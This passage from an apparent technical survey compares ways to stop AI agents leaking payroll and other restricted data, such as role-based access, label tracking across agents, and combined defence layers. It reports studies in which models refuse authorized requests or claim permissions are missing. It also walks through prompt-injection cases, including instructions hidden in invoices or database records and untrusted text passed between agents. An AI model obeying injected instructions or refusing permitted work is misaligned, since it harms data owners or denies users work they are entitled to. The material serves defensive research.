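| "One engineer earns eighty-eight thousand dollars" | No | Missed |
| "The two engineers average $91,000" | No | Missed |
| "Your order number is 88,000" | Yes | Blocked by mistake |
| "Our office closes on Friday" | No | Allowed |

T3 or T4 might still catch the average, because a language model can recognize that the sentence is about pay. Chen and colleagues tested these later stages on 100 cases with no recorded source, and the stages handled all of them correctly. But those cases stated the sensitive values directly, and none of the test categories covers calculated figures.

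The system passed 19 of 20 tests of how it traces values to their sources, but this score also overstates how well it does. Five of those tests contain values that are disguised or put into words, with "allow" as the expected answer, so missing such a value counts as a pass.

The three-agent example may therefore be harder than it looks. A budget report usually contains totals, not individual salaries, so T2 might find nothing to match in the sales agent's email.

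Matching values avoids the over-blocking that a session-wide record causes. In one published trace, an agent looks up a contact's phone number and then sends a meeting agenda that doesn't include it, and the software allows the message. In another, the software removes the number from a calendar note and lets the agent save the rest. The software keeps the number in memory, so it can still block a later alarm label that contains the number.

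### How a restriction gets lost between components

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a restriction disappears even though every component works correctly. A user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the software that issues the agent's credential reduces this to "may send mail". The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and accepts a message to anyone. Wei and Xiong use the same example and conclude that authorization is lost between components.

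Zhou and Zhang state a condition that rules this out. Every effect that the implementation allows must be an effect that the approved policy allows:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put the policy into practice.
- E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and rules allow to happen.
- α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, for example from a request to a mail server into "S goes to Bob".
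- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

Here ⟦P⟧ contains only "S goes to Alice", while the credential also allows "S goes to Bob". The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, so a test that checks only the agent's actions would miss the problem.

The condition allows an implementation to be stricter than the policy, even to refuse all email, so it guards against leaks but not over-blocking. It also doesn't guard against mistakes in the policy itself. If the company's policy mistakenly lets suppliers receive payroll averages, an implementation that follows it perfectly will too.

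Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions use fairly simple logic, α covers every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The descriptions can also go out of date. For example, a tool might start forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing each new version's code, documentation and network traffic with those of the previous version.

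To fix the problem in the mail example, the company can have the mail service check the recipient and content, or check them before the request reaches the service. The second option is usually more practical because few companies can change how an outside mail service works. A gateway can do this by holding the broad credential and applying the narrower rule.

### Delegation that can only narrow permissions

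An agent that gives part of a task to a helper also has to pass on the restrictions. In Muruaga's model, each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), made up of the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not take. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a helper whose role has scope S₂, the helper gets

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

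When an agent passes work to a helper, the helper gets only the permissions that the first agent has and its own role allows, and it inherits the first agent's prohibitions in addition to its own. For example, if the analyst's agent may read payroll and send email, and the helper's role covers email and calendars, the helper may only send email. The gateway calculates these restrictions, so neither agent can change them.

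An agent that can read salaries can write them into a helper agent's instructions, so giving the helper a narrow scope does not keep the data from it. Muruaga's gateway therefore keeps one history for the whole session. If a rule forbids sending anything outside after reading certain data, the gateway applies it even when one agent reads the data and another sends the message.

Muruaga tested the bans on 544 data-theft cases from a benchmark called InjecAgent, assuming that the model always obeys the attacker. With the full list of forbidden pairs, the gateway blocked every case. After he removed a single pair, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection depends on the list being complete. In separate AgentDojo runs, the controls lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

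The payroll email exposes a weakness in this design. A declared task can lift the ban on a pair of action types if it explicitly authorizes both, as the analyst's request does. A company that permits such exceptions would let the average go to the supplier, but without the exception, the ban would also stop the holiday notice. Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can also avoid the bans by splitting the work across two sessions.

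### Limits shared by several helpers

Limiting each helper separately does not limit the task as a whole. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, and the agent asks two helpers to buy it. Each may buy one, so together they can buy two. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared record in which each reserves the purchase before making it. The software must check how many purchases remain and reserve one in a single indivisible step, or both helpers could reserve the only purchase allowed.

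Disclosures need shared records too, or two helpers could each release a permitted average and together reveal one engineer's pay.

When a confirmation is lost, ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, and a service that supports this will recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead try a different tool or split the order in two, so the request looks new to the service. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the first request until someone finds out what happened to it. Holding the reservation until then can delay useful work, but releasing it too soon risks a second purchase.

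### Revoking permission after data has moved

Suppose the finance and audit departments have each authorized the same reporting agent, which uses a helper to draw charts. If finance withdraws its authorization, the agent should still be able to work for audit. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn authorization would stop both the agent and its helper. Conversely, if a helper belongs to another company, the first company's system may leave it active after it has lost its only authorization.

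Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent authorizations as arrows in a graph G. When someone withdraws the arrow e, the agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid authorizations connects to an original source of authority, and the backslash means "except". An agent loses its authority only if every such chain used e. In the example, nobody does. If audit withdraws as well, both the reporting agent and its helper lose their authority. The software has to calculate simultaneous withdrawals together, because each one alone would affect nobody.

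Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid authorization, but cancelling the whole branch would have stopped it. Their method kept the agent running in all of them. The method applies only where one authorization is enough. If an agent needs consent from two departments, a withdrawal by either should stop it. The method also does not send withdrawal notices, so an agent elsewhere may keep working until a notice arrives.

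None of this removes data that an agent already has. After finance withdraws, the reporting agent can still have payroll figures in its context while it works for audit. According to Zhou and Zhang, what revocation can achieve depends on how far the data or the action has got:

| Stage | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
| The agent has not read the data | Blocks the read |
| The agent has the data in its context or files | Does not remove it; other controls must limit its use |
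| The agent has submitted a request to a service | Stops the request only if the service cooperates |
| The recipient has the data | Cannot recall it |

### Passing labels between agents

Labels can restrict data that an agent has already read, but they have to survive the handover to the next agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of losing them in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, the design that keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The second agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

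The first two agents' planners never read the hidden instruction. But the first agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

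Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two. For the payroll email, a simplified request might be

`mail_agent(message="Send the content to the recipient.", variables={"recipient": supplier, "content": avg})`

The mail agent's planner reads only the message. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so those values must be passed in the variables, where they keep their labels. If the company has a rule about who may read payroll data, the mail agent's software can compare the supplier with the label on `avg` and block the email.

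The researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, about nine attacks out of 4,745. The researchers switched off all rules about data for these tests, so the results cover hidden instructions but not honest mistakes like the analyst's.

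The drop in task completion depends heavily on the model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Multi-CaMeL also requires each helper to have a single parent agent, and like CaMeL, it fails to track some implicit flows.

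*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels through a graph of the whole workflow. When one agent delegates to another, sends it a message, or rewrites or summarizes text, the software copies the labels to the result. It holds back risky actions, such as sending data outside, until it has checked the path that led to them. An average of two salaries would keep the "sensitive read" label, so SafeFlow should block the payroll email that OpenAgentFlow's matching misses.

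On 440 harmful workflows, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, and it wrongly blocked about 6% of harmless ones. The attack success rate rose to 22.8% when the researchers let only three of the seven labels pass between agents.

A language model assigns some of these labels and can miss a sensitive source. If the log lacks a link between two agents, the software cannot connect one agent's read to the other's send. The seven labels also don't specify who may receive the data. SafeFlow marks every email as an external transmission, so its default rules, read literally, would block even a payroll summary sent to the head of finance. The checks add an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

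### Services that do not cooperate

All these methods lose track of data once it reaches a service that ignores labels. Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools. Its first version, from November 2024, did not require servers to authenticate clients, or check who is connecting. A March 2025 revision introduced a standard method based on OAuth.

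In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Fudan University, measured what servers do in practice. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one the protocol's opening message, which confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

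| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% does not mean that two in five companies expose their records. One server, however, gave anyone access to over 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The survey covers only servers reachable from the internet, and servers inside company networks may be better or worse protected.

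*Exposed by Design* (2026), which used a different sample, found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, though some used fixed tokens. In a pool of 640 servers, it also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without authentication.

Servers that require a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample included only servers that the team could test from outside, so it may not be typical.

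A server that does not check who is calling cannot apply roles or reader sets, because it cannot tell the finance analyst from the supplier. A company therefore cannot rely on every service to enforce its restrictions. The company's own gateway can treat each outside service as a recipient and block payroll data from reaching it unless the data's label permits that. Once the data has arrived, any further protection depends on the service's operator.

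The company's own servers need protection from direct connections as well. The server with the customer records was meant for internal use, but outsiders could query it without going through any of the company's agents. A gateway that checked only those agents' calls would not have stopped them.

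## The approaches compared on the same cases

The six cases below involve the finance agent from the payroll example, which has permission to read payroll and send email. The company would want to stop all of them except the public notice.

1. The agent copies an engineer's social security number from the payroll table into an email to the supplier.
2. The agent emails the supplier the average salary of the two engineers.
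3. After reading payroll for another purpose, the agent emails suppliers the dates of public holidays.
4. A supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete a shared file, and the agent obeys. No secret goes anywhere.
5. A user pastes a password into a note that has no label, and the agent later emails the note to the supplier.
6. The head of finance, who is entitled to see payroll, asks whose sick pay suggests a serious illness, so that the company can dismiss those people first. The agent names them.

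| Case | Prompt filter | Sensitive-data detector | Plain RBAC | Session-wide tracking | Value-level tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity number | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| 2. Average salary | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| 3. Public notice | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it by mistake | Allows it |
| 4. Deleted file | May stop it | Misses it | Stops it if the role cannot delete files | Misses it | Misses it |
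| 5. Pasted password | Misses it | Usually stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| 6. Harmful answer | May stop it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The table is based on the assumptions that the detector scans tool-call arguments, the payroll labels are correct, and unlabeled data counts as public. Both kinds of tracking use only confidentiality labels. Under session-wide tracking, each message inherits the restrictions on everything the agent has read so far, while under value-level tracking it inherits only the restrictions on the data that went into it.

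A detector can easily recognize the whole identity number but might miss it if the agent sends it in pieces. *Silent Egress* (2026) gives the example of a four-character fragment, which looks harmless on its own. It recommends marking untrusted web content and tracking whether that content influenced a tool call, which can reveal an attack whatever the fragment contains. A confidentiality label can help in a similar way, because a piece of the identity number keeps the payroll label.

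Neither kind of tracking stops the deletion that the attacker's instruction in the invoice asks for, because no confidential data moves. A role without permission to delete files stops it however the attacker words the instruction. If the agent's job includes tidying shared folders, the company also needs integrity labels and a rule that untrusted text may not lead to a deletion. A prompt filter might also recognize the instruction.

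For the password, tracking would work only if the company treated all unlabeled data as restricted, which would also block harmless notes. *APPA* describes a compromise. The software marks data from an unlabeled tool as "unknown" and lets the agent keep working with it. When the agent tries to send the data somewhere, a program registered by the organization determines the label, up to a limit fixed in advance. If no such program is registered, the software refuses the call. A sensitive-data detector could determine the label for the note, so the company would not have to label every note beforehand.

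The harmful answer contains only information that the head of finance is entitled to see. The problem is how he intends to use it, which neither his role nor the payroll label describes. The company has to rely on a filter for forbidden topics, the model's own refusal, or rules for its managers.

### Prompts, an output check and flow tracking

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, compared several of these approaches on the same privacy leaks. An outsider talks to a personal assistant and tries to obtain records that the assistant may read but the outsider may not. There are no hidden instructions. The outsider instead makes the disclosure look like ordinary work, in one of three ways:

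- The outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.
- The outsider asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false entries. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves in place are the true ones.
- The outsider makes the request in one channel and has the agent write the details in another.

Four of the defences in the table below depend on a language model's judgment. The researchers developed the fifth, FlowSeal. It labels each record with its owner, tracks which records the agent has read, and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is not on an approved list, a separate language model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, and returns "safe" or "blocked".

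The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Shared document | Clean-up | Two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for consent checks | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Prompt with a strict consent procedure | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
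| General privacy prompt | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Language model that checks output | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The strict consent procedure came from an automated search for better prompts. It beat the simpler prompt against one of the attacks used in that search (1.9% leaked, compared with 3.4%), but did worse against all three new attacks. The procedure begins "when someone requests information", so it does nothing if the model doesn't recognize the request.

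The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal one at a time and repeated the shared-document attack. Without the interceptor, leaks rose to 28.4%. When they replaced the checking model with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, leaks stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. That version is close to session-wide tracking. FlowSeal's good completion rate therefore depends on a model judging whether each message draws on the protected records. The blocking rule should have prevented every leak, so the remaining 1.3% suggests that some disclosures bypassed the check or that the model scoring the runs made mistakes. Differences of about one percentage point between defences probably mean little.

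The harmless tasks required no sensitive information. In a separate test, the outsider had a legitimate need for the records and the owner would have consented if asked. FlowSeal's agent disclosed 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 67% for three consent prompts and 85.6% for the output check. It asked for consent less often, and as a result much of the legitimate sharing never happened. A company whose agents mainly handle authorized requests for sensitive data would care more about this result than about the 72.4%.

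Shim and colleagues did not test Fides, partly on the grounds that a language model does all its enforcement. This seems mistaken, because ordinary software checks the labels in Fides. Their study is strong evidence against relying on prompts, but it does not show whether FlowSeal is better than other tracking systems.

The clean-up attack was also tested on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked under a defence that only advised the agent whether to proceed, and none leaked under FlowSeal.

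### Telling the model who is allowed to do what

A simpler alternative to an enforcement point is to give the model the relevant permissions and let it decide. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *SudoBench*. They first examined the code of four related open-source agent systems and found that none gave the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions.

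Their benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both halves of a pair have the same request, document and tool, but one fact about authority changes, so that the agent should act in one half and refuse in the other. A model passes only if it gets both halves right, so one that always refuses scores zero. There are 45 pairs of each kind:

- The user either has permission for the action or lacks it.
- A document asks for the action, and its author is either a verified colleague or an unverified party.
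- A verified colleague's document asks for the action, and the session either has permission for it or lacks it.

The table shows the averages for ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the model receives | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8% |
| The source of each document | 20.1% |
| A list of permissions | 45.9% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Both, and software blocks every unauthorized call | 62.9% |

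With both kinds of information, the models refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40% with neither. But they failed 37% to 39% of authorized requests whatever information they had. In an audit of 500 such failures, the model refused in 22% of cases because it said the material was sensitive (e.g. "this is HR data"). In another 12%, it claimed that a permission was missing when nothing in its instructions implied this.

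No enforcement point can fix these failures, because it can only allow or block calls that the model attempts. In the payroll example, the software could permit a summary for the head of finance and the model could still refuse to write it. An organization that measures over-blocking should therefore run its agents without the new control first, so that it doesn't blame the control for refusals that were already happening. Some of the other failures occurred because the tests stopped after five turns. Excluding the runs that reached this limit raises the completion rate for authorized requests with both kinds of information from 62.9% to 66.7%.

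For two of the three kinds of pair, the software only has to look up a permission, as in ordinary RBAC. For the third, where the answer depends on who wrote a document, it has to identify which text led to the call, which requires integrity labels and tracking. The 62.9% figure assumes that the software does this perfectly, so it is an upper limit for real systems.

### The 105 AgentDojo attacks

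*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language with strict types. A type can specify what a program may do, such as which tools it may use, and ELBA rejects programs that don't fit the required type before running them. It also checks information-flow labels while the program runs.

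The comparison of ELBA with CaMeL used AgentDojo's Slack environment, where pairing each of 21 user tasks with each of 5 injection tasks gives 105 attacks. It covered four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and three ways of wording the injections. No attack succeeded against either system, even with the policy checks switched off.

If a vendor reports that its product stopped every AgentDojo attack on a current model, the result is uninformative unless some of those attacks succeed on the same model without the product. *APPA* left AgentDojo out of its tests for this reason. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Some older results have the same problem, but studies in which many attacks succeeded before the defence was added, such as the test of Progent with GPT-4o,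 still show that the defence helped that model.

The result does not show that current models are immune to injection, because the attacks have been public since 2024, all 105 come from one environment, and CaMeL keeps its planner away from untrusted data even without policies. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. They therefore ran a harsher test, in which the part of the agent that read an injection received it as its only instruction. Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded with policies.

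Adaptive attacks also make the benchmark informative again. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against injections that a language model rewrote after seeing which ones worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%. It reached 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", because the attacker could write the injection as an ordinary list item. Attacks on Progent and two other systems that restrict actions succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task. Ma and colleagues note that the protection from systems that track information flow does not depend on how an injection is worded, if their policies are correct.

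AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much legitimate work a defence prevents. With no attack, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them, while CaMeL completed 13 to 17 without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Scores for completing tasks under attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill, so even a perfectly protected agent could not finish the task.

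### Likelihoods and rules

A filter that catches 95% of attacks in a test will probably catch many similar ones later, but it might miss the next one. ELBA is meant to guarantee that no sequence of text can lead the agent to break the policy, as long as its assumptions hold.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better judgment about context cannot close this gap. An attacker can always construct a situation in which a forbidden disclosure looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the norms in response will also block legitimate disclosures. For example, a supplier could claim by email that its contract entitles it to average pay figures. Some contracts do, so a model that reads only the email cannot reliably tell whether the claim is true. A rule that requires approval from the head of finance applies no matter how convincing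 the email is.

A rule protects only what it covers, however, and only while its assumptions hold. The guarantees in *APPA*, for example, assume accurate tool descriptions and trustworthy enforcement software. FlowSeal is proven to keep protected data from unauthorized recipients unless the checking model makes a mistake, so in practice its protection is also probabilistic. The same is true of any value-level system that uses a model to estimate which inputs mattered.

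| Control | What it promises | What the organization has to supply | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A chance of catching text that resembles known attacks | A threshold, and tests on its own data | False alarms, and new tests as attacks change |
| Sensitive-data detector | A chance of finding items in its categories | Categories, and rules for masking or blocking | Spoiled or blocked text |
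| Plain RBAC | No call outside the role | Roles, and a check on every route to a tool | Regular reviews of roles |
| Session-wide tracking | No message to anyone who may not receive everything the agent has read | Labels for data and an up-to-date list of recipients | Harmless messages blocked after a sensitive read |
| Value-level tracking in ordinary code | No direct flow of restricted data to an unauthorized recipient | Labels, tool descriptions and release rules | Slower agents, unfinished tasks and upkeep of the descriptions |

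Looking up a role or comparing two labels takes almost no time; the delays come from extra model calls. FlowSeal added 37% to the running time and about two cents to the cost of each run, partly because the agent kept rewriting blocked messages. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it lets the agent write new programs as it learns more.

Blocked work is usually the larger drawback, and filters do not necessarily block less than access controls do. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI's filter reduced the completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, while Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced completion the most on four of the five models.

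None of these comparisons measured the staff time needed to write and maintain labels, roles and tool descriptions. For an organization with hundreds of tools, that time could easily be the deciding factor.

### The case for layering

The six cases support combining controls. Value-level tracking stops the average but misses the password, and a detector does the reverse. A narrow role can stop the deletion, which both would miss.

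Combining layers helps most when they fail on different cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which a system should block. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action. The patterns missed 13.4% of the bad actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.4% of the bad actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent mistakes would let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

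Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share of bad actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the patterns and the judge, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n is about 2.1. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. The second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer.

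A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that combinations of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions by itself, but caught a few that those combinations had missed.

This evidence supports combining different kinds of controls, but it only indirectly supports adding data tracking to a filter, because all of Yang's layers examined one action at a time. The layers also weren't tested against an attacker trying to get past them. The patterns missed 52.9% of the actions in a set they weren't written for.

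By the same reasoning, session-wide and value-level tracking are a poor combination if they use the same labels. If someone forgets to label a new payroll column, both will let its data through. A detector that searches the outgoing message doesn't depend on that label and could still catch an identity number.

### The case against relying on layers

Every added layer can also block legitimate work, and these mistakes add up, as a filter's false alarms do over several tool calls. If three controls each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, independently, together they block about 14%.

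Real combinations can be much worse than this, because one control may interfere with another. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 combinations of one to four defences, drawn from a set of 13, with an undefended agent on AgentDojo. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Marks around untrusted content, and a limit on available tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
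| Four defences that mark text, clean it twice and check tool calls | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The four-defence stack has a perfect security score because the agent did almost nothing. In the attacked runs, it never made a call that could change anything, such as sending a message. When the researchers designed attacks for each complete stack, 8% succeeded against the pair and 8% against the four-defence stack, so the additional layers didn't help against those attacks either.

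Of the 38 harmless tasks that failed with four defences, 30 failures were attributed to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence removed text that the next needed to confirm that a tool call was part of the user's request, though each worked as intended by itself. Repairing the handovers between defences raised completion from 5% to 35%, with attacks still at zero, but this was less than half the undefended agent's rate. Delays can also build up. A tool-call checker combined with a text cleaner took an average of 935 seconds per task, compared with 15 for the undefended agent.

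The 13 defences do not include data tracking, but similar problems could arise with it. If a text cleaner rewrites a tool's result and returns it without its label, the tracking software will treat any salary in it as unlabeled data. An organization that combines these controls should therefore test them all together, on its agents' ordinary tasks as well as on attacks. In the payroll example, those tests should include the summary for the head of finance and the holiday notice.
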